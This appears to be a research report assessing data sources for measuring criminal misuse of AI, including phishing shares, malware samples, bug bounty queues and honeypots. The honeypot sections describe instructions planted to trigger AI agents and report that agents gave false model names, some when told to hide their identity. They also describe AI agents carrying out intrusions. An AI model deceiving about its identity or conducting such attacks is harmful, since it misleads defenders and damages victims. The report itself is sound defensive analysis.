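November's sample was the smallest of the three, which makes the starting share less certain but probably does not explain the jump. Even if the sample had contained only 50 emails, two of them AI-made, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.5% to 14%, far below 56%. Hoxhunt also found similar or lower shares in earlier months. A bigger problem is that this interval is valid only if the emails are independent, and phishing emails are sent in campaigns, so a thousand copies of one message are evidence of only one instance of AI use.

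### Why the number of phishing sites barely moved

If AI had caused a large increase in phishing, other measures should have risen too. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) counted 287,995 phishing sites in November and 295,691 in December, a rise of 2.7%. Its count of email campaigns fell by 6%, from 14,980 to 14,091.

If the AI-made emails came on top of the usual ones, Hoxhunt's percentages imply a much larger change, with phishing reports more than doubling in a month. Suppose employees reported 1,000 phishing emails in November, of which 960 showed no sign of AI. If they reported another 960 such emails in December, and these made up only 44% of the total, the total must have risen to about 2,180.

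The APWG's figures don't rule that out, because the two organisations count different things. The APWG counts a site once even if criminals advertise it through thousands of customised links. It counts email campaigns by unique subject line, so a million emails with the same subject count as one campaign. Criminals could therefore have sent many more emails without adding many sites or subjects.

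A simpler explanation is that criminals replaced old templates with ones built with AI. If total phishing stayed level, switching about half of their output could have produced the jump. Few criminals need to have made that choice themselves, because one maker of phishing kits, which are ready-made packages of emails and fake pages, can supply hundreds of buyers with a template built with AI. Those buyers' emails would all carry the same HTML comments, even if some of the buyers had never used a model.

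One group can have a large effect on BEC figures. The security company Fortra, which contributes to the APWG's reports, recorded a 136% rise in BEC attacks seeking a wire transfer in the last quarter of 2025. It attributed the increase to Scripted Sparrow, a gang that it believes sends as many as 6 million emails a month. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), the number of these attacks then fell, before rising by 88% in the second quarter, again largely because of that gang. A group this large could greatly change the measured share of AI-written emails by changing its template.

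Filters could also have created part of the jump. Hoxhunt's data includes only emails that get past filters, so its AI share rises if AI-made emails become better at evading them, even if criminals send no more of them. For this to explain the whole jump, an AI-made email would have to become about 30 times as likely as before, relative to other phishing, to reach an employee and be reported. That is a large change for one month, but filters do differ greatly. When researchers at Teesside University sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 to three mail services, Outlook let through 96%, Gmail 86% and Yahoo 10%. The number of such emails reaching a company's inboxes would therefore depend heavily on its filter.

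The season probably contributed too. Fake offers, such as free phones and airline rewards, were the most common theme among the AI-assisted emails from November and December, and Baker and Cartier think the themes reflect the time of year. A decline in January would make sense if some of these campaigns ended with the holidays.

The best explanation is that a few successful AI-made templates replaced older ones and got past filters unusually well. Hoxhunt could test this by counting each template once. If the December share then fell from 56% to, say, 10%, most of the surge would be due to the spread of a few templates. If it stayed near 56%, many criminals would have adopted AI at about the same time, which would be much more important for a warning system.

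### Why the companies' estimates disagree

KnowBe4, which sells security training and email protection, has published a far higher estimate. It reported that 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed between 15 September 2024 and 14 February 2025 "exhibited some use of AI". The last six weeks of that period fall in months for which Hoxhunt put the share below 5%.

| Emails examined | Evidence of AI | Period | AI share |
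|---|---|---|---|
| Spam detected by Barracuda | Wording | April 2025 | At least 51% |
| BEC detected by Barracuda | Wording | April 2025 | At least 14% |
| Phishing that passed filters and was reported to Hoxhunt | HTML comments, design and wording | January to November 2025 | Under 5% each month |
| Same | Same | December 2025 | 56% |
| Same | Same | January 2026 | 40% |
| Phishing in data from KnowBe4's email filter | "Some use of AI" | September 2024 to February 2025 | 82.6% |

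These figures could differ widely even if nobody had made a mistake. In a hypothetical set of 100 phishing emails, four use a page template with a model's typical HTML comments, 26 have model-written text in an older template, 50 have human-written text that AI corrected or varied, and 20 involve no AI. An analyst who looks for templates would report 4%, one who looks for AI-written text would report up to 30%, and one who counts any use of AI would report 80%.

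"Some use of AI" is the broadest of these definitions and the least useful for a sensor, because the share of attacks that meet it has little room left to rise. It may also include ordinary automation. MediaPost's *Phishing For AI* reports KnowBe4's finding that 92% of "polymorphic" attacks used AI. A polymorphic attack is a series of almost identical emails whose small differences make them harder to block. A model can produce these variations, but so can a simple script that changes a name or a number. Hoxhunt still finds emails in which such a script has failed and left a placeholder like "##victimdomain##" in the text, and these emails did not become rarer during 2025.

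KnowBe4's figures are also hard to compare with each other. MediaPost gives the increase over the previous year as 53.5%. If that is a relative increase, the earlier share was about 54%, but if it means percentage points, the share was about 29%. For 2026, The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026) reports AI use in nearly 86% of phishing campaigns over six months, whereas the 2025 figure of 82.6% was a share of emails. Campaigns can differ greatly in size, so the two figures do not show a trend. The headline of KnowBe4's announcement (2026) calls the attacks "AI driven", a stronger description than "some use".

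All three companies sell protection against malicious email and benefit when customers worry about it, so their figures call for caution, though they aren't necessarily wrong. Hoxhunt's low estimates for most of 2025 are more credible in this respect because they contradicted the industry's marketing. The Barracuda figures deserve the most weight because the researchers tested their detectors on emails of known origin.

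Even the measured trend in phishing depends on the source and the periods compared. KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing Threat Trends Report, Vol. 8* (2026) reports a 29.8% increase in phishing in 2026. The APWG counted 1,069,681 phishing sites in the second quarter of 2026, which was 25% more than in the last quarter of 2025 but 5% fewer than in the second quarter of 2025.

### How the APWG collects its reports

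The APWG relies mainly on phishing emails sent in by its members and the public, and on the addresses of phishing sites that members submit to its database, the eCrime eXchange. It uses these to count unique phishing sites, different email subject lines and the brands that phishers imitate. None of these counts measures whether anyone used AI.

Outside researchers can sometimes obtain more than these totals. The APWG's address feed doesn't include the text of emails, but *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (2023) used 2,109 phishing emails obtained through the eCrime eXchange to study how models could reproduce such messages. Someone with similar access could run an AI-text detector on a sample from every month to measure AI use without depending on one security company's customers.

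The sample would still depend on whether people's reports get through. Some mail systems treat a forwarded phishing email as an attack and block it. The APWG warns that this reduces the number of reports it receives at its public address, one of its main sources. Its campaign count has varied widely over the same period, and its site count much less.

| Quarter | Email campaigns | Phishing sites |
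|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 81,710 | 892,494 |
| October–December 2025 | 45,355 | 853,244 |
| January–March 2026 | 35,583 | 971,181 |
| April–June 2026 | 83,951 | 1,069,681 |

Between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, phishing campaigns fell by 56% while phishing sites rose by 9%. Campaigns then more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, with over half of that quarter's total recorded in June. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) describes this as a rebound and says that email systems "sometimes" block forwarding. It does not estimate how many reports were lost, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall and recovery came from changes in phishing and how much from changes in report delivery.

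The APWG appears to have become more cautious about this measure. Its report for the last quarter of 2025 called the number of different subject lines a possible "rough proxy for the amount of phishing taking place". The report for the second quarter of 2026 called it only a general measure of variety.

Blocked forwarding could also bias a measure of AI use. Mail systems are most likely to stop messages they recognise as harmful, so the reports that arrive would contain an unusually high share of new or well-disguised emails. If AI-made emails are better disguised, they would be overrepresented in the APWG's collection. AI could also raise the campaign count without any increase in the number of emails sent. Hao and colleagues found that attackers use models to produce several versions of one message, and each new subject line counts as another campaign.

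### Quarterly reports and live feeds

The APWG published its figures for April to June 2026 on 28 August, between 59 and 149 days after the events they cover. If reports arrived evenly through the quarter, the average wait was about 104 days. The December figures that could check Hoxhunt's jump appeared on 18 February, between 49 and 79 days after the events. A government deciding in early January whether the jump was real would have had no APWG figure to check it against.

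Live feeds such as PhishTank and OpenPhish are much faster, publishing new phishing addresses within hours. PhishTank is a public site where volunteers submit suspected addresses and vote on whether each one is phishing. OpenPhish offers a free list and sells more detailed versions that are updated more often. Researchers use these feeds as a source of real attacks, as in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), which tests how well AI email assistants recognise phishing.

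That study also shows the limits of these feeds for measuring AI use. The researchers took real addresses from both feeds but had a Google model write the accompanying emails, because they thought AI-written text would better represent current threats. This is reasonable in a test of defences, but the resulting collection can't be evidence of how often attackers use AI, because it was built on the assumption that they do.

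A live feed could still support a fast sensor if the analyst examined phishing pages instead of emails. A program could visit each new address, save the page's code and search it for HTML comments like those Hoxhunt describes. It would have to do this within hours, before the page disappeared, and from connections that did not look like a security company's. Grouping pages with nearly identical code would show whether a rise in these comments came from many new designs or from one popular kit. The analyst should run the same search on new legitimate pages. If AI-style comments became equally common there, the rise would reflect a general change in how people build websites.

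### Scoring spam and phishing

The scores below rate each stream as a measure of AI misuse on the 0-to-3 scale. The last row is for the proposed page-scanning sensor just described.

| Sensor | Latency | Noise | Access | Manipulability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam: share that a text detector flags at one mail company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Phishing: share of reported emails with signs of an AI-made template | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
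| Phishing: APWG count of sites | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Phishing: share of pages in a live feed with signs of an AI-made template | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Spam gets 1 for latency because the Barracuda results became public about two months after the data ended. It gets 1 for noise because the researchers measured labelling errors but did not establish how well one company's customers represent everyone else. The error measurement is also getting old. Only totals are public. Changing the AI-generated share of spam would require large senders to cooperate, though each could do its part with little effort.

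Attackers may already be distorting the results of AI-text detectors by accident. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) describes how attackers hide harmless text inside phishing emails to mislead filters. A detector that reads the whole message would score the hidden text too. A hidden passage copied from a novel could make an AI-written email look human, and AI-written padding could make a human-written email look AI-generated. Analysts should therefore test only the text that a recipient would see.

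Phishing scores lower for noise because nobody has published error rates for the template markers, and the APWG's count of phishing sites doesn't show which were made with AI. A kit-maker can also remove the markers in minutes by deleting every HTML comment from a template. A fall in the share of templates with markers would therefore be weak evidence that criminals had stopped using AI, especially after someone had published the list of markers.

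The APWG's campaign count is much easier to inflate than its site count. Raising December's site count by a tenth would have taken almost 30,000 additional sites. About 1,400 invented emails with different subject lines, which one person with a script could send in an afternoon, would have raised the campaign count by a tenth unless the APWG had screened them out.

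## Looking for AI use in malware submissions and decoy servers

Malware collections hold the programs that attackers run on victims' computers, and decoy servers record what intruders do after they break in. Both can give firmer evidence of AI use than the style of an email, because a program that calls an AI model must contain some way of reaching it. But the collections also contain many files that no criminal ever used. On decoy servers, a few AI agents (models that choose and carry out a series of actions) are hard to recognise among millions of ordinary automated attacks.

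### How malware collections work

The best-known shared collection is VirusTotal, which Google owns. Anyone can upload a suspicious file, and dozens of antivirus programs then scan it. Victims, company security teams and researchers submit files, as do some attackers who want to know whether antivirus programs recognise their malware. Free users can look up a file and read the scan results. Paying customers can also download files, search their contents and see whether several files came from the same submitter.

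The first-seen date is the day VirusTotal first received the file. The author may have written the program years earlier, or may not have used it yet.

VirusTotal identifies a file by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Any change to the file produces a new hash, so one program can appear as hundreds of files. For example, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, lists 12 AI-related files from customers' computers. They belong to five malware families, and eight are versions of one program.

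MalwareBazaar, run by the Swiss project abuse.ch, is more open than VirusTotal. Anyone with a free account can download its files, so outsiders can repeat an analyst's work. But it is much smaller and accepts only files that contributors already believe to be malicious. An analyst looking for unfamiliar malware would do better to search VirusTotal, then share confirmed files through MalwareBazaar for others to check.

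### Malware that calls a model

Some malware sends a prompt to an AI model while it runs, then acts on the answer. The prompt, the access key and the network request can all serve as AI markers.

LAMEHUG is a well-documented example of malware that uses a language model to write its commands during an attack, rather than carrying a fixed list. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe how Russian state-sponsored hackers used it against Ukrainian targets. It arrived as an email attachment, and Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* examined a version that posed as an AI image generator. That version could produce images while it queried a language model for the attack in the background. Analysts could prove AI involvement because the code contained both the prompts and the calls to a hosted model.

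CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, learned of the emails on 10 July 2025 and published its findings a week later. Without a date for the first attack, the delay between it and publication can only be put at a week or more. Mittelsteadt and colleagues instead date CERT-UA's discovery to June, while Wehner credits Google with the discovery.

SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a more systematic search for such malware. Researchers at the security company searched a year of VirusTotal files for text in the format of AI companies' access keys and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless files that exposed a key, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so a key alone is a poor marker of malware. The researchers also searched for prompts and used a language model to judge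 whether each one was malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware of this kind.

A prompt can look harmless too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Google's Gemini model to write a short program that downloads and runs a file. Many legitimate installers also download and run files, so an analyst has to examine how the rest of the malware uses the code Gemini returns. Google observed HONESTCUE in September 2025 and published this analysis about five months later.

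Conversely, network traffic can look like AI use even if no model helped with the attack. Akamai, an internet security company, found malware that hid its communications among what looked like requests to a model. It also cites SesameOp, a backdoor whose operators sent it commands through OpenAI's programming interface.

### Malware written with a model's help

Malware written with a model's help may never contact a model when it runs, and the finished program may contain no trace of how it was written. VoidLink, a toolkit for controlling Linux servers, shows how much an investigation can depend on luck.

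Check Point, a security company, identified the first samples of the VoidLink malware in December 2025. Its initial report credited the developers with "a high level of technical expertise", and the quality of the code suggested a large team. The investigators then found a folder that the developer had left open to the internet. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the folder held source code, test results and planning documents, including instructions that an AI coding assistant had saved automatically.

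The plans described three teams working for up to 30 weeks, but the earliest plan was dated 27 November, and by 4 December the program worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. The investigators gave the same plans to a coding assistant, which began to produce code resembling VoidLink's. They concluded that one person had probably directed a model to write almost all of the program.

A copy of VoidLink had reached VirusTotal by 4 December, and Check Point announced the AI finding 47 days later, on 20 January. Check Point named no victims, so the 47 days are counted from an upload rather than an attack. The security company Elastic later obtained VoidLink source code from another data dump, but its *Illuminating VoidLink* relies on Check Point for evidence of AI use.

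Without the open folder, analysts might still believe that a skilled team wrote VoidLink. The case shows that one person can make advanced malware with AI, but it doesn't show how often this happens. In a later review of criminal forums, Check Point Research (2026) found that the more capable AI users leave far fewer traces there. Proven cases may therefore come mostly from careless developers.

Other evidence of AI-written code is weaker. The ransomware FunkSec, which locks victims' files for payment, went through at least seven versions in six days. Unit 42 thinks this pace suggests help from a model, but a programmer can release several slightly different versions in a day without AI. The evidence is stronger for COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange. Google Threat Intelligence Group found long explanatory log messages in the kit's code, as well as references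 to Lovable, a service that builds websites with AI.

The Lovable references tie the kit to a particular tool, but the log messages are ambiguous. Google's analysts treat them as a sign of AI-written code, while Unit 42 treats verbose logging as a sign of research code that no real attacker would use. A sensor that counted such messages as AI markers could therefore flag researchers' demonstrations as well as criminals' tools.

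### How much AI malware reaches victims

In the most recent count that gives a total, Unit 42 collected 405 distinct files with some connection to AI, of which only 12 (3%) had appeared on customers' computers. The others were mostly demonstrations, files that organisations had submitted to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with AI brand names, such as cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename.

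Even the 12 files found on customers' computers are not 12 clear cases of AI misuse.

| Malware | Files | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several researchers think a model helped to write it |
| Fake recipe app | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a disguised "AI application" |
| Oyster backdoor, disguised as Dropbox | 1 | Unit 42 links this kind of installer to AI coding tools |
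| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Attackers delivered it through an AI-enabled chain of infection |
| Fake component of a Chinese antivirus program | 1 | Attackers delivered it alongside AI-branded bait |

None of these descriptions mentions a program that called a model while running. The number of files is also a poor measure of their reach, since the fake recipe app alone appeared at more than 50 organisations.

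The 3% figure also relies on old data. The report came out in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers end in June 2025, before the public reports on LAMEHUG, HONESTCUE and VoidLink. Any file created after June 2025 would count as "never seen" even if it had since infected thousands of customers. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI malware criminals use now, though it still shows why counting files in public collections can mislead.

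A better sensor would count programs on real computers:

> How many distinct malware programs that call an AI model while running appear each month per million customer computers that one security company monitors?

This excludes most demonstrations and counts near-identical files once. It would still miss malware like VoidLink, which would need a separate, much less certain estimate.

### PromptLock and other false alarms

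On 26 August 2025, the security company ESET said it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. The program had appeared on VirusTotal and used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write the scripts for its attack. ESET said the program looked like a proof of concept and reported no victims, but news coverage often presented it as a new criminal weapon.

In early September, researchers at New York University recognised PromptLock as their own prototype, which they had uploaded to VirusTotal while testing it for an academic study. ESET updated its report to say so, but still described the program as the first known AI-powered ransomware.

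ESET had correctly identified what the program did, so a more accurate AI detector would not have prevented the false alarm. ESET lacked evidence about who had made the program and whether anyone had used it in an attack. One clue was the ransom address, which belonged to Bitcoin's creator, so no criminal could have collected the money. Unit 42 found similar addresses in other demonstrations, along with settings that pointed the program at the tester's own machine. An analyst can look for such clues, but the simplest safeguard is to wait until someone finds a file on a victim's computer before counting it as misuse.

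Publicity can also create false signals. Unit 42 found that organisations upload publicly reported AI malware, often the same file several times, to check whether their defences catch it. An analyst who counts submissions could mistake these tests, prompted by a single news story, for a wave of attacks.

The way attackers test their malware can make it look more or less common than it is. One VirusTotal submitter uploaded many slightly different HONESTCUE files, and Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the submitter may have been testing whether antivirus programs caught them. Counting each file separately would make one developer's work look like a trend. More careful attackers test their malware privately, so it may not enter a shared collection until a victim or investigator uploads it.

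Someone could also plant a marker, such as a key or prompt that the program never uses, to mislead investigators or attract attention. Running the file in isolation can show whether it depends on a model's answer. No similar test exists for planted signs of AI-written code, because a comment in a model's style looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

Analysts still can't dismiss AI ransomware. CyberScoop reports that in late June 2026, ten months after the PromptLock announcement, the security company Sysdig recorded an extortion attack in which an AI agent did most of the work, from reconnaissance to the ransom note.

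### How decoy servers test for AI agents

A decoy server, or honeypot, looks like a vulnerable computer but has no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to log in is almost certainly an intruder. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore expect almost no false positives. This expectation applies only to detecting an intrusion, not to deciding whether an AI agent was behind it.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, built a decoy for this purpose: a fake remote-login service on 10 internet addresses in several countries (Reworr and Volkov, 2024, *LLM Agent Honeypot*). The server displays an instruction aimed at language models, such as to enter an unusual command. An AI agent may follow the instruction, but an ordinary script can't understand it.

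A person could also follow the instruction, so Palisade measured response times. In its tests, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the text and type an answer. Most scripts are equally fast, so speed only helps to rule out people. Palisade calls a visitor that follows the instruction a "potential" AI agent, and a "confirmed" one if it also responds quickly.

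Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a public dashboard, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues give later totals.

| Period covered | Attempts | Potential AI agents | Confirmed AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months or so | 8,130,731 | 8 | Not given |
| To December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| To early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

By December 2025, there had been fewer than one potential agent per million attempts. But one attacker can make many attempts, and the busiest address alone made 156,368. The potential agents include repeats too, since all 14 came from seven addresses, and two almost identical addresses produced six of the detections.

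The number of potential agents did not rise between December and early 2026, although another 4.4 million attempts should have produced about four more at the earlier rate. With so few independent cases, this could be chance, but the test may also have become less effective. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden instructions are generally unreliable against frontier models and can reveal the decoy to the agent. The 1.7-second threshold is also based on GPT-4o, and newer models may reason for longer before they act.

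Even if the test missed 95% of agents, the 14 detections would imply about 280 agents in 21 million attempts, or 13 per million, so autonomous agents would still be a tiny part of the mass attacks on this kind of server. This estimate doesn't hold if the test catches no current models. Palisade could check for that by regularly sending its own agents to the decoys.

It also does not extend to other attacks. Reworr and Volkov note that their decoys did not imitate high-value systems and could not detect people who use AI for only part of an attack.

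### Recent catches by other decoys

In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) described a more elaborate intrusion on MadPot, its network of tens of thousands of decoys. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decoy posed as a server that connects AI models to outside tools. One fake tool appeared to supply cloud passwords. The intruder chose that tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool descriptions, then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It tried five ways of copying data, switching to another when one failed.

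AWS had "moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent. It reasoned that a person would have needed longer and that an ordinary script could not have used unfamiliar tools, but acknowledged that a carefully written script could be just as fast. The 348 milliseconds may even be evidence against an AI agent, since a simple program could scan the descriptions for words such as "credentials" in that time. The visitor's changes of method after each failure are better evidence of an agent, although a script can also include alternatives.

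AWS also reported that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose roughly 800%, from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, compared with 80% for other technologies. Attackers could have made all the attempts on AI software with ordinary scripts, without using AI. Their number would rise if more companies installed AI software and criminals targeted it as a result, or if AWS set up more decoys that imitate it.

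Decoys can also catch malware in use. *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell* (Bill and Jones, 2026) describes a program that an attacker used to exploit a flaw in web software. The security company Darktrace captured the program on its decoy network and judged it to be entirely AI-generated. Unlike a file on VirusTotal, this one came with evidence that someone had used it in an attempted intrusion, but analysts still need separate evidence that a model wrote it.

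Other evidence suggests that Palisade's unchanged count does not reflect AI attacks in general. Sysdig's *AI agent at the wheel* (2026), published in May, reports an intrusion in which an AI agent chose its actions in real time after the initial break-in, the first such case the company had recorded.

### Working out which model is attacking

*Say Shibboleth*, which shares an author with Palisade's study, proposes that decoys replace hidden instructions with requests for information that a real service might require. In one decoy, a visitor seeking access keys must name the AI model it uses and write several short texts, such as a log entry about the request.

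The system first checks the name against a list of names that agents often give falsely. If no credible name remains, it examines the writing. It breaks the text into sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to the unusual ones, and finds the known model whose past writing has the most similar pattern. Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models and identified the right one about 90% of the time.

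The names agents gave would have been misleading on their own. Agents gave at least one false name in 32% of the test runs, and 13 of the 15 models at some point claimed to be the same retired version of Anthropic's Claude. Anyone who counted these claims would have blamed a model that nobody was using. When the researchers told agents to hide their identity, the names became even less reliable, but the agents' writing still helped to identify the model.

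The 90% figure comes from attacks that the researchers staged using only AI agents, so it does not show how well the system would distinguish agents from people. The comparison of writing also requires samples from each model, so the system could mistake a newly released model for an older one until the researchers add samples of it.

### Scoring malware collections and decoys

The scores use the same 0-to-3 scale as before.

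| Sensor | Latency | Noise | Access | Manipulability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal: new programs that call a model | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Proven cases of malware written with a model's help | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Palisade's decoys: visitors that pass its AI tests | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AWS's decoys: attacks on AI software | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

VirusTotal subscribers can search new uploads quickly, but analysis can take months, as with HONESTCUE, so VirusTotal gets 1 for latency. It gets 2 for access because paying customers can inspect the files, and 0 for manipulability because one person could upload hundreds of variants in an afternoon. Proven cases of AI-written malware get 0 for latency because most such malware may never be recognised. Faking a set of development records as detailed as VoidLink's would take more work than uploading a file, though a model could help with that too.

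Palisade's dashboard is the fastest of the four, and the group also offers access to its research data. However, it has confirmed only three agents, so one researcher testing an agent on the decoys could raise the total by a third. AWS's count is harder to distort, because raising its third-quarter figure by 10% would take about 620,000 extra attempts. A modest network of computers could still make that many, given that a single address made over 150,000 attempts on Palisade's decoys.

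Attackers have also fed false information to decoys. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a case in which attackers planted the web addresses of legitimate security companies, leading other defenders to block those companies.

All four sensors score 0 for noise, but decoys would be the easiest to improve. An operator could keep a group of decoys unchanged for comparison and test it every month with current AI agents, ordinary scripts and human volunteers. The results would give the true and false positive rates needed to correct the count. Doing the same for AI-written code would be harder, because malware analysts rarely learn how real malware was written.

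## Reading bug bounty and vulnerability reports

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to steal data, take control of a computer or crash it. A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who find such flaws and report them privately, so that the software's owner can fix them before criminals find them. Most people who file reports are doing legitimate research or hoping for a reward, so these reports are less direct evidence of misuse than malware samples. They can still show when AI makes flaws easier to find, and lists of exploited flaws can show whether attackers are exploiting flaws faster.

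### The path of a report

Many companies receive reports through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. A security team then triages each report, which means reproducing the problem and deciding whether it is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. If it is a vulnerability, developers write a fix, and the company usually announces the flaw when it releases the fix.

The announcement normally comes with an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a public list that gives each flaw an identifier. Flaws in a company's own website often don't appear there, because customers have nothing to update. If there is evidence that attackers have used a catalogued flaw, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can add it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, which gives federal agencies a deadline for fixing it.

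The free data-transfer program curl, which is built into phones, cars and servers, has an unusually full public record of the vulnerability reports it receives. Its founder publishes the numbers, for example in Stenberg (2026), *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. The main sources for HackerOne are its research report, HackerOne (2026), and two articles by executives, Rice (2026), *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, and Lee (2026), *Navigating the AI Wave*. Together, these sources give a rough timetable.

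| Step | Usual delay |
|---|---|
| Report to verdict | 36 hours at curl (2019–2024); within 24 hours for 92% of new critical reports at HackerOne (October 2026) |
| Report to fix | 62 days on average at HackerOne; a median of under 15 days for critical flaws |
| Fix to CVE entry | Up to about eight weeks at curl, which waits for its next release |
| First attack to KEV listing | Days to years, because CISA needs evidence of exploitation |

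A change in the rate of discovery therefore shows up in a private queue weeks or months before it reaches the catalogue. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026, curl had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for a release on 24 June. When a researcher reported a severe flaw on 15 September, the team confirmed it within hours and shortened the release cycle, but the details still did not come out until 29 days later.

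The catalogue also understates the change, because its growth depends on how fast developers fix flaws. Rice reports that submissions to HackerOne rose 76% in the year to March 2026, with the valid share unchanged, while defenders fixed only about 19% more flaws. If publication follows the fix, an analyst watching only published flaws would have seen about a quarter of the increase. HackerOne's backlog of valid, unresolved reports grew 131% in two years. The 62-day average may also understate the true delay, since it includes only resolved reports.

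### What happened at curl

AI can change the number of reports, the share that are valid and the speed of exploitation, but these measure different things. More reports may mean only that text has become easier to write. More valid reports mean that people can find more flaws, through better tools or greater effort. Faster exploitation is the most closely related to misuse because it involves attackers. curl's records show how much the number of reports and the share that are valid can diverge.

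| Period | Reports a month | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Confirmed a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | About 7 | 15.4% | About 1.1 |
| First half of 2025 | About 9 | About 5% | About 0.4 |
| Spring 2026 | Over 30 by late May | 15–16% in April | About 5 |

In 2025, the number of reports rose, but fewer of them described real flaws. Stenberg judged about a fifth of that year's submissions to be "AI slop", meaning plausible text about flaws that did not exist. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. Only one report in 20 was valid, so the team spent roughly 30 to 240 person-hours per real flaw. It stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

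Then the reports improved. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), from March the team received about twice as many reports as in 2025, and the share that were valid returned to its old level. By May, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), the team was receiving more than one report a day and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. In an email of 18 May, he mentions 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as the team had received in two months two years earlier.

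Ending the bounty could explain part of the improvement, since it removed the incentive to submit junk reports for money. Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), gave a different explanation: "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". HackerOne's figures support him. Lee says AI-driven volume arrived there in February, when most programs were still paying, and Rice found that the share of valid reports stayed the same even though the total was much larger.

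Slop reports were less widespread in 2025 than curl's experience suggests. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programs that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the others' report volumes were flat or slightly down. An analyst who saw only curl's queue would have reported an industry-wide flood. The later rise in good reports was much broader. Maintainers from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had noticed it too, although this was an informal poll and maintainers who had seen a rise were more likely to answer.

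Counting AI-assisted reports separately would no longer help. curl once asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but according to LWN, a Linux news site, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. By autumn 2026, Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI.

### From XBOW to Mythos

In 2025, an AI tool called XBOW became the first non-human to top HackerOne's US leaderboard, with 285 reported vulnerabilities. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* attributes XBOW's success to confirming each flaw with conventional, deterministic tests rather than relying on a language model's assessment.

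Fully autonomous agents filed more than 560 valid reports in the period covered by HackerOne (2025). SecurityBrief gives their success rate as 49%, about twice the platform's usual 25%. At that rate, they submitted roughly 1,150 reports in total. The high success rate may be due as much to checking findings before submission as to the models. A weaker model whose findings are strictly tested can produce a higher share of valid reports than a stronger model whose user submits everything it suggests.

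Report volume rose sharply in 2026. HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March, of which about 11,700 were valid, compared with roughly 6,700 a year earlier, assuming the same share was valid. The share of valid findings rated critical or high also rose, from a historical 26–28% to 32%. By these figures, the number of serious findings about doubled. Total submissions in the third quarter were 130% higher than a year earlier.

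Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and at first gave access only to selected organisations. The surge began earlier, in February at HackerOne and in March at curl, so Mythos cannot have started it, though it may have added to later counts. Wehner notes that Anthropic's announcement of hundreds of flaws in well-defended software alerted many observers, who then argued about how significant the flaws were and whether smaller models could have found them.

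curl offers a useful check on such announcements, because its maintainers assess every claim themselves.

| AI-assisted review of curl | Issues reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 |

Together that is seven out of 72. Most of the rest were real problems. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that 41 of the 45 findings in the November scan identified a real problem, but the team considered 36 of those ordinary bugs. An AI company's count of "vulnerabilities" may therefore be several times larger than the count a maintainer would accept.

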